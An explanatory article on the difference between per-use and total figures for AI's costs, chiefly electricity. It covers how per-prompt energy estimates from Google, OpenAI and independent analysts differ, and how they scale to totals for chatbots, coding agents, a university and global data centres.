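# Per-use and total figures in arguments about what AI costs society

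## Two ways to state the same cost

People state the cost of artificial intelligence (AI) either per use or in total. A per-use figure gives a cost, benefit or risk for one unit of use, such as one prompt (a message typed to a chatbot), one task, one conversation or one mile in a driverless car. A total figure sums the same quantity over every use by some group, firm, sector or country in a stated period. Both kinds appear in arguments about electricity, water, jobs and safety, and people who start from per-use figures often reach the opposite conclusion from people who start from totals.

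In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second. The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that data centres, the buildings full of servers that run AI and most other online services, used about 485 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2025. That is about as much electricity as Germany generates in a year, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Both figures can be right, but someone who has seen only the first may think the worry about AI's electricity use is silly, while someone who has seen only the second may feel guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe.

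### Watt-hours, megawatts and terawatt-hours

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device uses energy. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a device uses when it runs at one watt for one hour. *Measuring electricity*, a primer from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of a 40-watt bulb that uses 200 Wh in five hours. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is a thousand watt-hours, a megawatt-hour (MWh) a million, a gigawatt-hour (GWh) a billion and a terawatt-hour (TWh) a trillion.

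A megawatt measures how fast a site draws electricity, which matters to whoever must build the power line, while a megawatt-hour (MWh) measures how much the site has used, which matters for the bill. A site that draws one megawatt all year uses 8,760 MWh. The average American home used 10,457 kWh in 2024, according to the EIA, so one megawatt would supply about 840 homes. Spread evenly over a year, 485 TWh is a constant draw of about 55,000 megawatts. For comparison, the whole United States consumed about 4,200 TWh in 2025, according to the EIA's *Use of electricity*.

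The table converts some familiar amounts of energy into the equivalent number of short chatbot answers, using Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per answer. The household and car values come from Hannah Ritchie's *Does that use a lot of energy?*, an online tool for comparing everyday energy use. They are based on typical British appliances and habits, and the car value is the energy in its petrol.

| Amount | Energy | Equivalent in short answers |
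|---|---|---|
| LED bulb, one hour | 10 Wh | 30 |
| Full phone charge | 20 Wh | 60 |
| Boiling a full kettle | 100 Wh | 300 |
| One washing machine load | 800 Wh | 2,400 |
| One mile in a petrol car | 1,000 Wh | 2,900 |
| Average US home, one year | 10,457 kWh | 31 million |
| One terawatt-hour | 1 trillion Wh | 2.9 trillion |

### The sum that joins the two figures

A per-use figure and a total figure for the same thing are connected by a simple identity:

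total = number of uses × mean cost per use + costs not tied to any one use

or, in symbols, *T* = *N* × *m* + *F*. The last term, *F*, covers whatever nobody can assign to a particular prompt: training (the computation that produces a model before the public uses it), machines that stand idle in case demand jumps, and the construction of the data centres themselves. Andy Masley, a blogger on AI and the environment, builds up the climate cost of AI in the same way, starting from the number of prompts times the average energy per prompt, then converting to emissions and adding training and the manufacture of chips.

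It helps to keep *F* separate because its size per use depends almost entirely on the number of uses. Training the model Grok 4 took about 0.31 TWh, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Our World in Data cites. Spread over a billion answers, that would be 310 Wh each, far more than the energy used to produce the answer itself, but over a trillion answers it would be only 0.31 Wh each. The total training energy is the same in both cases, and asking one more question doesn't change it.

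Some costs could sensibly go in either term. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes idle machines in the energy of each prompt but leaves out training. A total based on such a figure needs training added separately, but adding idle machines again would count them twice.

Nothing in the identity is special to electricity. *N* could be miles driven and *m* the injuries per mile.

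### What counts as one use, and what counts as its cost

Two definitions have to be settled before *N* and *m* mean anything. Both come from life cycle assessment, the standard method for adding up a product's environmental burden from raw material to disposal. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Environmental Management* (2009), whose text is identical to the international standard ISO 14040, defines the functional unit as the "quantified performance of a product system for use as a reference unit", meaning what counts as one use. *Functional unit and reference flow*, a teaching page from the French university UTC, compares a car with a bus using the unit "moving one person over 10 km". The choice of unit matters because a bus burns more fuel than a car per vehicle, but a full bus burns much less per passenger.

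Possible units of AI use include a prompt, a whole conversation, a finished piece of work, and a task delegated to an agent, an AI system that works through many model calls and tool steps. A person who types one instruction to an agent has sent one prompt, but the agent may call the model fifty times before it finishes. An analyst who counts that prompt as one use and multiplies by the energy of a single short answer has mixed two units, so the result does not measure the energy used. The finished task is often the better unit for comparing two systems, since one may need a single prompt where the other needs six and a correction.

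The system boundary separates what an analyst counts from what the analyst leaves out. For a chatbot answer, an analyst might count only the chips that run the model, or also the rest of the server, the idle machines, the cooling, the training and the manufacture of the hardware. Our World in Data's total includes servers, cooling and lighting, but excludes the user's laptop or phone. It also includes email, video streaming and online banking, since data centres run those too. So the two numbers at the start differ in boundary as well as in scale, because one covers a single AI product and the other covers nearly everything people do online.

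### Median and mean

Suppose people use a system ten times in a day. Nine of the uses cost 1 unit each, and the tenth, a long and difficult job, costs 41. The total is 9 + 41 = 50 units.

The median is the middle value when the uses are sorted by cost. Here the fifth and sixth uses both cost 1, so the median is 1. The mean is the total cost divided by the number of uses, or 50 ÷ 10 = 5. Multiplying the mean by the number of uses gives the true total of 50, while multiplying the median by the number of uses gives only 10.

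Only the mean can always be multiplied by the number of jobs to get the total, because the mean is the total divided by that number. The median doesn't determine the total. If the cost of the difficult job rises from 41 to 4,001, the total rises to 4,010 while the median stays at 1.

The median is still the better answer for someone who wants to know what an ordinary request costs, since no use in the example costs anything close to 5 units and most people would be better informed by the answer 1. Elsworth and colleagues report a median for roughly this reason, because a small share of very heavy prompts pulls the mean away from the typical user's experience. But multiplying the median to get a total can mislead, because a hundred questions from real users will probably include a few of the heavy ones. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI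 electricity demand*, object to a *Washington Post* article that took the electricity of a median query and equated a hundred questions with heating a burrito. The word "average" can also cause confusion because in ordinary English it can mean either statistic, and Altman's essay does not specify which one its "average query" is.

### Average and marginal effect

If building the machines behind those ten uses and keeping them switched on adds 30 units, however many people use them, the third term of the identity is 30. The total is then 80, and the average effect, the total divided by the number of uses, is 8.

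The marginal effect is the change that one more use causes. If the machines have spare capacity, an eleventh use of the light kind adds 1 unit, so a person who skips it expecting to save 8 units will save 1.

Chris Preist, a researcher at the University of Bristol, made this point in a comment below Ritchie's newsletter post about the energy tool. If a public swimming pool's footprint comes to 3 kg of carbon dioxide per swim, an additional swimmer does not add another 3 kg, because the water is already warm. Preist was criticizing the practice of assigning each video stream a share of the energy used by the internet's network equipment, which draws nearly the same power whether or not anyone is streaming.

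The marginal effect can also be larger than the average. If ten uses fill the machines, an eleventh requires a second set and so adds 31 units. The marginal effect of a block of demand can therefore differ greatly from that of a single use. One prompt will not cause a utility to order a gas turbine, but a large new data centre might.

### Two opposite errors

A small per-use figure does not imply a small total. The argument that AI's electricity use must be trivial because each answer takes a third of a watt-hour leaves out *N*, the heavy uses and everything in *F*. Elsworth and colleagues conclude that the impact of one prompt is low, but that the scale of adoption still makes the total worth reducing. The total can even rise while the per-use figure falls. According to the IEA, energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centres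 rose by 50% in 2025 because people used AI more and for more demanding work.

Altman uses both approaches in his essay. His aside about the oven and the light bulb is a per-use argument. A few paragraphs earlier, he argues from the total when he warns of harm from "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people".

The other mistake is to infer from a large total that each use must also be large, as in the argument that each question to a chatbot must be a heavy burden because data centres use as much electricity as Germany generates. Masley replies that AI uses a lot of energy because people use it a lot. At 0.34 Wh each, the 485 TWh that data centres used would power about 1.4 quadrillion short answers, or nearly 500 a day for every person alive, which is far more than people ask for. But according to Our World in Data's breakdown, about two-thirds of that electricity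 ran data centres that do not focus on AI, and the rest covers training, idle machines and long agent tasks as well as short answers. The gap therefore does not show that a short answer uses hundreds of times more electricity than stated.

### The figure depends on the decision

Whether the third of a watt-hour or the 485 TWh is the right figure for the cost of AI depends on the decision it is meant to inform. Cost accountants met the same difficulty a century ago with factories and railways, whose overheads stay much the same however much they produce. Clark (1923), an economist's treatise on overhead costs, has a chapter entitled "Different Costs for Different Purposes". Similarly, the life cycle standard prescribes no single method and ties the choice to the intended application.

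A student deciding whether to ask a chatbot one more question needs to know the marginal effect of a short answer. A university reporting its electricity use needs the mean per use across everything its staff and students do with AI, including agents, multiplied by the number of uses. If the university is considering training its own model, most of the total will be in *F*, and the per-use figure will help little. An engineer who must connect a new data centre to the grid cares mainly about power demand in megawatts at one place and at the busiest hour of the year, which neither 0.34 Wh nor 485 TWh shows.

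## Checking what a per-use energy figure counts

Published figures for the electricity used by one prompt range from about 0.03 Wh to 150 Wh, mostly because people count different things. Five checks usually show why two figures differ: what counted as one use, which parts of the system the figure includes, whether it is a median or a mean, how its author obtained it, and what date it describes. These checks are best done in that order, because correcting for cooling or idle machines won't make two figures comparable if one describes a short answer and the other an hour of work by a coding agent.

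### What counted as one use

The best-documented figure is Google's 0.24 Wh, which Elsworth and colleagues give for the median text prompt to Gemini Apps, the company's AI assistant, in May 2025. It excludes requests for images and video, as Axios noted in *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025).

"Text prompt" is a loose unit, because a prompt of any length counts as one. The software developer Simon Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, complains that neither Google nor OpenAI discloses which model answers a typical query or how many tokens it involves. (A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.) For GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* estimates that a short typed question uses 0.3 Wh. If the user also pastes in 10,000 tokens, about the length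 of a long magazine article, the estimate rises to 2.5 Wh, and with 100,000 tokens, or some 200 pages, it rises to almost 40 Wh.

### Which parts of the system the figure includes

Elsworth and colleagues metered the power supplies of the machines that run Gemini, including the machines for the smaller models that sort and route incoming prompts. They measured over periods of a day or longer, then divided the energy by the number of prompts to get a figure with four components.

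| Component | Wh per median prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 |
| Idle machines held ready for surges and failures | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other building loads | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

The last component comes from power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity a whole site uses divided by the electricity its computers use. Google's average is 1.09, so the rest of the site adds 9% to the computers' electricity use. Besides training, the measurement leaves out data storage, the user's device and the network that carries the prompt to Google.

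Google also reports 0.10 Wh for the same prompts. This figure counts only the active chips, as people who cite it usually explain, but it also comes only from the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues used those sites to imitate a laboratory benchmark, in which the hardware is always busy. Across all of Google's data centres, the chips use 0.14 Wh on average. The 0.24 Wh figure is 2.4 times the 0.10 Wh figure because choosing the lowest-energy sites reduces the result by a factor of 1.4, and leaving out everything except the chips reduces it by a factor of 1.7.

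Other analysts count more of the energy behind each use than Google does. Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, twice Epoch AI's earlier figure of 0.3 Wh. The newer figure includes a share of the energy spent on developing the model, which the older one leaves out, so the increase doesn't show that chatbots have become twice as wasteful.

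### Median or mean

Elsworth and colleagues calculate Google's median from the average energy per prompt of each model behind the assistant, rather than by sorting individual prompts by energy. They rank the models from the lowest average to the highest, count prompts up this ranking until they reach the halfway point, and report the average for the model that handled the halfway prompt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people send 100 prompts. A small model answers 60 of them at an average of 0.2 Wh, a medium one answers 30 at 0.5 Wh, and a large one answers 10 at 5 Wh. The reported median is 0.2 Wh. The total is 12 + 15 + 50 = 77 Wh, which makes the mean 0.77 Wh, nearly four times the median. The ten prompts to the large model account for about two-thirds of the electricity.

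Google wanted a figure that described a typical user and that it could compare from month to month. A mean would change even if nothing had changed for most users, because it is affected by the heaviest prompts and by models with so few users that their machines sit mostly idle, and both vary a lot over time.

In *Big tech’s selective disclosure masks AI’s real climate impact* (2025), the climate and energy writer Ketan Joshi argues that the median hides what matters for the climate. He notes that Google's paper has "Google Scale" in its title but describes a single query. Readers can't tell whether a minority of long reasoning prompts uses much of the electricity, although Google could easily have published the mean and range alongside the median. Joshi also suspects that a large share of AI text appears without anyone asking for it. A figure for the Gemini assistant leaves out such text,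 including the paragraph that Google now places above its search results.

In a later post, *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, Joshi (2026) points out that Google's total electricity use rose from 31 TWh in 2024 to 43 TWh in 2025, and he calls the emphasis on per-prompt gains "efficiency-washing". The rise does not show that Google's median per-prompt figure is wrong, because the total also includes search, video, cloud services and the training of new models. Joshi's criticism that Google gave no mean is stronger. Google's engineers could publish one without any new measurement, because their method starts with the total energy and the prompt count for each model.

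### Measured, modelled or merely stated

OpenAI has explained its figure much less fully than Google has. Altman wrote in a parenthesis that an average query uses 0.34 Wh, but he did not say which model, period or parts of the system the figure covered. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query* (2025), welcomed a number from inside the company but warned that much was missing from it. The figure has some value because OpenAI is in a position to know, but a reader cannot tell whether to compare it with Google's 0.24, 0.14 or 0.10 Wh.

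When companies publish no measurement, outsiders can build an estimate from the hardware up. Epoch AI did so for GPT-4o a few months before Altman's essay, in these steps:

1. Producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each parameter (adjustable number) that the model uses. Epoch AI assumes 100 billion such parameters and an answer of 500 tokens, which gives 2 × 100 billion × 500 = 100 trillion operations.
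2. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform 989 trillion operations a second, so at full speed the answer would need about a tenth of a second of one chip's time.
3. Chips that serve chatbots reach perhaps 10% of full speed, which raises the time to about one second.
4. With its share of the server and the building, each chip can draw 1,500 watts, and on average it draws about 70% of that, or 1,050 watts.
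5. One second at 1,050 watts is 1,050 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 0.3 Wh.

Several of these inputs are guesses. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4o, and Epoch AI says that other reasonable assumptions would give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh. But critics can see each assumption and replace it, which they can't do with Altman's unexplained number.

### The date of the figure

For two years the most widely repeated figure was ten times higher. In October 2023, when no AI company had published a figure for its chatbot, *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023) arrived at about 3 Wh in two ways. One was to multiply Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search by ten, because Alphabet's chairman had remarked that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. But the remark was about money, and the search figure was fourteen years old.

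De Vries checked the result against an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers. Running at full power around the clock, those servers would use 564 MWh a day, or 2.9 Wh for each of 195 million daily requests. He wrote "at most" before that figure because real servers do not run at full power all day. Others dropped the qualification when they repeated the claim that a ChatGPT query uses 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search.

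Epoch AI later traced the server count to an assumption that each query involves 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, which is about 1,500 words and far longer than the answers most people receive. So part of the fall from 3 Wh to 0.3 Wh came from correcting an unrealistic assumption, and part was real progress, since newer chips do more work per watt-hour and GPT-4o probably uses fewer parameters per token than the model of early 2023. Google reports that the energy used by its own median prompt fell even faster, 33-fold in the year to May 2025, and at that pace a per-use figure is nearly useless without a date.

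Google's 0.24 Wh figure is a year and a half old, and no AI company seems to have published a newer one. According to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, Google's 2026 report again cites the 33-fold fall. Mistral AI, a French developer, has published emissions and water figures for its chatbot but not its energy use per answer. Anthropic has published no per-prompt figures.

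In September 2026 the consultancy Sustainable AI Group released CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of models that outsiders cannot meter. Its developers ran more than 2,400 tests of open models on known hardware, and they match each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it. By default, the *CLEER Dashboard* assumes the US average PUE of 1.45, while Google reports 1.09. That difference alone makes a default CLEER estimate a third higher than one for the same computation in a Google data center.

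### Published estimates on a common basis

Bahi (2026) tries to apply these checks to the whole literature in *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates from 13 sources, released in October. For each estimate, Bahi recorded the functional unit and which of five components it covers: the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines, building overhead, and the manufacture of the hardware. Of the 132 estimates with a value in watt-hours, 127 count the chips and 112 count the rest of the server. Only Google's estimate counts idle machines in full, and none includes manufacture.

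Bahi then converts the estimates to a common boundary of server plus building. If a source counted only the chips, Bahi multiplies its figure by 1.72, which is roughly Google's 0.24 divided by its 0.14. If a source counted the server but not the building, Bahi multiplies by 1.13, a typical PUE. Bahi leaves the other 110 figures unchanged. The method is rough because the factor of 1.72 includes Google's idle machines, which the common boundary is supposed to exclude, and cannot account for how busy the hardware was. Applied to Google's own 0.10 Wh, it gives 0.17 rather than 0.24. But only three estimates need that factor, and when Bahi recalculated seven of the task values with other multipliers, or with none, they changed by at most 12%.

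Which model or service the source describes matters far more. The 33 estimates for a short chat answer differ by a factor of 100, from 0.032 Wh for a small open model to 3.3 Wh, which is de Vries's figure after conversion. Five of them describe the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a typical large commercial service, and these differ by only a factor of 1.8, from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh. The five are Google's measurement, Altman's statement and three calculations built up from the hardware, including Epoch AI's and one by Microsoft researchers, Oviedo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*. Their agreement makes it hard to believe that such an answer uses 3 Wh. But only one of the five is a measurement, so the support is weaker than five measurements would give, and the spread grows to a factor of 4 once Bahi adds estimates for two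 other commercial models.

The table gives Bahi's value for the main tasks, with the number of sources behind each.

| One use | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 5 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 2 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 2 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 2 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 2 |
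| One task delegated to an agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |
| One session with a coding agent | 321 | 41–1,200 | 2 |

A delegated task uses about 440 times as much electricity as a short answer, which makes the functional unit by far the most important of the five checks. However, the evidence is much weaker below the first row. In the database, 12 of the 19 task values rest on a single source. One modelling study supplied 91 of the 134 estimates, including nine of the ten behind the value for reasoning models. The video figures come from open models at modest resolutions, because no company has published measurements for its closed video models or for its agents. Bahi describes the collection as a curated selection, not a systematic review.

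### What a delegated task uses

The figure of 150 Wh for a delegated task comes from one person's records. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, set out the calculation in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026). Over eight weeks that summer, he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which logs exact token counts on the user's computer. The prompts set off just over 14,000 model calls, about 12 per prompt. Those calls processed 3.2 billion tokens, or nearly 3 million per prompt, while a plain chat exchange involves around a thousand tokens.

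The log repeats each call's totals on several lines, so adding up every line gives more than double the correct figure. Claude, which helped with the analysis, also doubled an early total by counting two copies of every file. Hausfather noticed only because the total looked too high.

The second half of the work, converting tokens into electricity, depends on assumptions. Hausfather tried three published sets of conversion factors and settled on about 170 kWh, with a range from 70 to 330, or a mean of 150 Wh per prompt. Multiplying his 1,138 prompts by a published figure for chat would have given about 0.3 kWh.

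Most of the uncertainty comes from stored context. Each time an agent takes a step, such as opening a file or running a test, its model re-reads everything in the session so far. This re-reading made up 96% of Hausfather's tokens, while the model's output made up 0.4%. A re-read token needs less energy than a new one because the servers keep earlier results in memory, but nobody outside the laboratories knows how much less. Hausfather assumes it needs 10% as much, the ratio in Anthropic's price list, and tries 1% and 25% as limits.

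The estimate depends heavily on the ratio between the energy used to re-read a token and the energy used to read a new one. Hausfather's agents re-read about 3.1 billion tokens. Couch, whose conversion factors are one of the three sets Hausfather used, estimates that a million new input tokens take 390 Wh. At that rate, the re-reading took roughly 12 kWh if the ratio is 1%, 120 kWh if it is 10% and 300 kWh if it is 25%. Two of the three sets use the same 10% ratio, so agreement among them does little to show which ratio is right.

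Couch had made a similar estimate from his own logs in January 2026 and got a much lower result, 41 Wh for his median session against Hausfather's 600 or so. He started from Epoch AI's figure of 40 Wh for a prompt of 100,000 tokens and used Anthropic's prices to divide the energy between tokens read and tokens written. He calls the result "napkin math". As a check, he calculated that his sessions used about 75 Wh per dollar at Anthropic's list prices. At that rate, the company's annual revenue of roughly $10 billion implies a constant draw of about 85 megawatts for answering all its customers. An Epoch AI researcher had separately estimated more than 80 megawatts.

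Couch's and Hausfather's estimates of energy per token are close, at roughly 70 and 60 Wh per million tokens. Nearly all of the fifteen-fold gap in their energy per session comes from session length. Couch's median session ran to about 592,000 tokens and Hausfather's to around 10 million. Hausfather was running large data analyses with several agents at once, and he says he uses far more than most people. Bahi's 321 Wh for a coding session is the midpoint between the two men's figures and describes neither man's use. For applying either estimate to someone else's work, that person's token count, which the agent's log records, is a better starting point than the number of prompts or sessions.

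## Scaling one use up to a total and forecasting it

### From a billion answers to 155 TWh

A billion short chat answers a day would use 0.12 TWh a year at Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh each, a constant draw of about 14 megawatts. Data centres that focus on AI used about 155 TWh in 2025, according to Our World in Data, roughly 1,250 times as much. Either people ask far more than a billion questions a day, or the average answer uses far more than 0.34 Wh, or most of the electricity goes to something other than answering questions.

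Using a higher query count closes little of the gap. ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025, and it has grown since. OpenAI now counts 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with the company's Adam Fry. At 26 messages per user a week, roughly the average for 2025, they would send about 4.5 billion messages a day. At 0.34 Wh each, those messages would use 0.55 TWh a year. The real count is probably higher, since people use ChatGPT more often over time, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Competitors also add to the total, and Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). But even three times ChatGPT's electricity would be less than 2 TWh a year.

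Assuming more energy per question doesn't close the gap either. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie describes an IEA calculation that raises both the number of queries and the energy per query. Ten billion queries a day, about as many as people type into Google, would use 3.65 TWh a year at 1 Wh each. That is about 2% of 155 TWh, and Ritchie calls the other 98% a puzzle.

The two figures in this puzzle could both be right. The IEA bases its total on server shipments and the power those servers draw, rather than adding up queries, so the total covers whatever the servers do. The total is uncertain. S&P Global puts the electricity use of all data centres in 2025 at 788 TWh against the IEA's 485, although cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out, probably explains more than half of the difference. An error of that size would hardly change the puzzle.

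The table compares some known volumes with the 155 TWh total. Most of the volumes are from 2026 and the total is from 2025, so the shares are, if anything, too high.

| Use | Volume and energy per unit | TWh a year | Share of 155 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages | 4.5 billion a day at 0.34 Wh | 0.55 | 0.4% |
| All chatbot queries, on the IEA's generous assumptions | 10 billion a day at 1 Wh | 3.65 | 2.4% |
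| ChatGPT images | 1.5 billion a week at 1.2 Wh | 0.09 | 0.06% |
| Google's API traffic | 32 billion tokens a minute at 60–390 Wh per million | 1.0–6.6 | 0.7–4% |
| Training Grok 4 | One run | 0.31 | 0.2% |

The image count comes from the same interview with Fry, and the 1.2 Wh figure is Bahi's. Other companies' software calls Google's models through its API, and Rijo reports that this traffic grew 40% in three months. The energy range for this traffic is rough. The low end is Hausfather's rate for coding sessions in which the model mostly re-reads stored text, and the high end is Couch's rate for new input. Both rates are estimates for Anthropic's models, not Google's.

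Nobody has published usage volumes for most of the remaining electricity. To use a tenth of the 155 TWh, people would have to delegate about 280 million agent tasks a day at 150 Wh each, or make 340 million short videos a day at 124 Wh each. Reaching that many tasks would take 14 million people using agents as heavily as Hausfather. Neither volume looks likely for 2025, though agents have spread quickly since.

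The electricity used for training is hard to estimate because developers rarely disclose it. Fifty training runs the size of Grok 4's would use a tenth of the total, but that excludes the many experiments developers run and the training runs they abandon partway. Based on existing estimates, Our World in Data judges that running models probably uses more electricity than training them. If Google is typical, idle machines can't explain much of the gap, since they account for only about 10% of the energy in its per-prompt figure. But new sites that are still gaining customers may be much less busy.

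Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is AI that people use without opening a chatbot, such as the summaries above search results, the ranking of social media posts, advertising, translation and content moderation. Ritchie reaches this conclusion by elimination, because the companies that run these services don't say how much of their computing goes to each, but it fits the arithmetic better than any of the alternatives. If it is right, the number of prompts people type is a poor guide to AI's total electricity use, even if the per-prompt figure is accurate.

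### How a few long queries change the total

Even for a chatbot alone, multiplying the typical energy use per query by the number of queries underestimates the total. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft modelled a service that answers a billion queries a day with a large model. Their median of 0.31 Wh per query would give 0.31 GWh a day, but their modelled total is 0.73 GWh.

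Overhead explains part of the difference. The total includes a factor of 1.31 to allow for demand that rises and falls during the day (1.08), network equipment (1.10) and spare machines (1.10). Without that factor, the total implies a mean of about 0.56 Wh per query, nearly twice the median. Half of the simulated answers are shorter than 300 tokens, but some are several times longer, and energy rises roughly in proportion to length.

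They then replaced a tenth of the queries with long ones, like those a reasoning model produces when it works through a problem before answering. These have a median length of 5,000 tokens and a median energy of 3.9 Wh. This raises the service's electricity use from 0.73 to 1.7 GWh a day. The ordinary queries use about 0.66 GWh, so the long ones use over 1 GWh, or about 60% of the total. A company could honestly report the median energy per query for this service, and it would barely differ from the median for a service with no long queries.

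Oviedo and colleagues assumed the 10% figure because it makes long queries account for about half of all tokens, which matches public records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Traffic there may not resemble traffic in a consumer chatbot. Their model also assumes 500 tokens of input for every query, so it poorly represents agents, which spend most of their tokens re-reading.

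### A university's total

Garland and Heneghan carried the same reasoning through to an organization that buys AI services and can't meter them. Their case is an Australian university with 20,000 students, and their model has two parts. The first estimates the energy of a single request:

*E* = *P* × (*i* × *a* + *o* × *b*) ÷ 3,600 × PUE × 1.31

Here *P* is the power in watts of the machines that serve the request, *i* and *o* are the numbers of input and output tokens, and *a* and *b* are the seconds of machine time that each input and output token takes. Dividing by 3,600 converts watt-seconds to watt-hours, and 1.31 is Oviedo and colleagues' overhead factor. The simulation draws token counts at random for six kinds of request, from general chat to deep problem solving, and runs each on four hypothetical large models based on published open ones.

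The second part works out how many requests the university makes. For students and for staff, it multiplies the number of people by the share who use AI in a given week, the number of messages each user sends and the number of weeks in the working year. It then adds the model calls that agents and other software make without anyone typing a prompt.

The median request uses 0.297 Wh and the mean request 0.797 Wh. The 10% of requests that use the most energy account for 57.8% of the electricity, and the top 1% account for 22.6%. A general chat request uses 0.26 Wh on average, and a deep problem-solving request 5.5 Wh.

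The table compares the modelled electricity with the median multiplied by the number of prompts people send. The last three rows give the causes of the shortfall as factors that multiply together.

| | 2026, present use | 2026, with university support | 2030, heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts people send (millions a year) | 17.2 | 32.1 | 64.6 |
| Model calls (millions a year) | 19.4 | 44.2 | 140.2 |
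| Modelled electricity (MWh) | 17.3 | 53.9 | 287.4 |
| Median × prompts (MWh) | 5.1 | 9.5 | 19.2 |
| Shortfall | 3.4 times | 5.7 times | 15 times |
| Mean above median | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Model calls per prompt | 1.13 | 1.38 | 2.17 |
| Calls heavier than the reference mix | 1.12 | 1.53 | 2.57 |

Someone who used the median would therefore miss about 70% of the electricity today and 93% in the 2030 scenario. Using the mean instead corrects most of the error today, but much less of it in 2030. In that scenario, agents use 78% of the electricity, and many of their calls include long documents or the results of earlier steps. Even with every call counted, multiplying by the reference mean of 0.797 Wh gives only 39% of the 2030 total, because a mean is valid only for the mix of uses it came from.

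The reliability of these factors depends on their inputs, of which hardware speed is the best supported. Garland and Heneghan tuned one parameter on six published speed tests and then predicted the results of 13 others, 12 of them to within a factor of two. Some evidence also supports the number of messages. Garland and Heneghan take 30 per active user a week as the most likely value for present use, and records from ChatGPT and two American universities give averages between 26 and 49.

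The ratio of 2.7 between the mean and the median depends on an assumed mix of requests. In the university model, for example, general chat makes up only 20–40% of requests, and nobody has measured whether that is right for a university. The researchers also assumed the number of calls that agents make, based on general evidence about agents rather than on university records. They describe the 2030 case as a stress test, so the factor of 15 shows what could happen if agents spread widely and isn't a forecast.

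Their median is close to the figures from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, although they did not adjust the model to match. The agreement with Microsoft's figure is less reassuring than the others because the model uses several of Oviedo and colleagues' assumptions, including the overhead factor and the power that busy machines draw.

The estimate for present use is 17.3 MWh, with a range of 3.1 to 47.1 MWh. Random differences between prompts average out in a total that covers 17 million of them. But if the assumed AI model is too small, the estimate for every prompt is too low, and adding more prompts doesn't correct that. The same is true of any large total that rests on one uncertain per-use figure.

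A university that wants a better estimate would gain more from usage records than from a more precise energy figure. At Hausfather's rate, 16 people using coding agents all year would use as much energy as the model's present total for the whole university. A survey that asked staff and students how many questions they ask a chatbot could easily miss these people, but their use would show up in the token counts on the university's bills. Garland and Heneghan also recommend asking suppliers for the mean energy of each kind of use and the number of model calls behind it.

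### Efficiency, users and type of use

A forecast has to project the per-use figure as well as the number of uses, and they usually move in opposite directions. The IEA separates three trends: how efficiently AI does a given task, how many people use it, and what they use it for. They combine as follows:

growth in electricity = growth in users × growth in work per user ÷ efficiency gain

"Work per user" means the amount of computing each person's use would require if efficiency stayed the same. It rises when people ask more often or switch from short questions to reasoning, video or agents.

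According to the IEA, energy per task is falling tenfold a year, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and major AI companies reported three times as many active users as a year earlier. If all three figures described the same activity, work per user would have had to grow fivefold to produce the 50% rise, since 3 × 5 ÷ 10 = 1.5.

The fivefold growth is only an illustration, because the electricity and efficiency figures don't quite describe the same activity. The electricity figure includes training, and the efficiency figure follows a fixed task. Many people who could now get last year's quality of answer for a tenth of the energy choose this year's best model instead, so efficiency across all data centre work improves more slowly than efficiency on a fixed task.

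The energy of Google's median prompt fell 33-fold over the year to May 2025. Oviedo and colleagues treat this as evidence that gains of 8 to 20 times are realistic, and it does show how quickly a large company can improve a service. But the electricity saved depends on the mean, which may have fallen much less. Google's median is the average energy of whichever model handled the halfway prompt when prompts are ranked by energy use. If a small model's share of prompts rises from 45% to 55%, the halfway prompt moves from a larger model to the small one, and the reported figure can drop sharply even though no model has become more efficient. Sending easy questions to a small model does save electricity, but the fall in the median doesn't measure how much.

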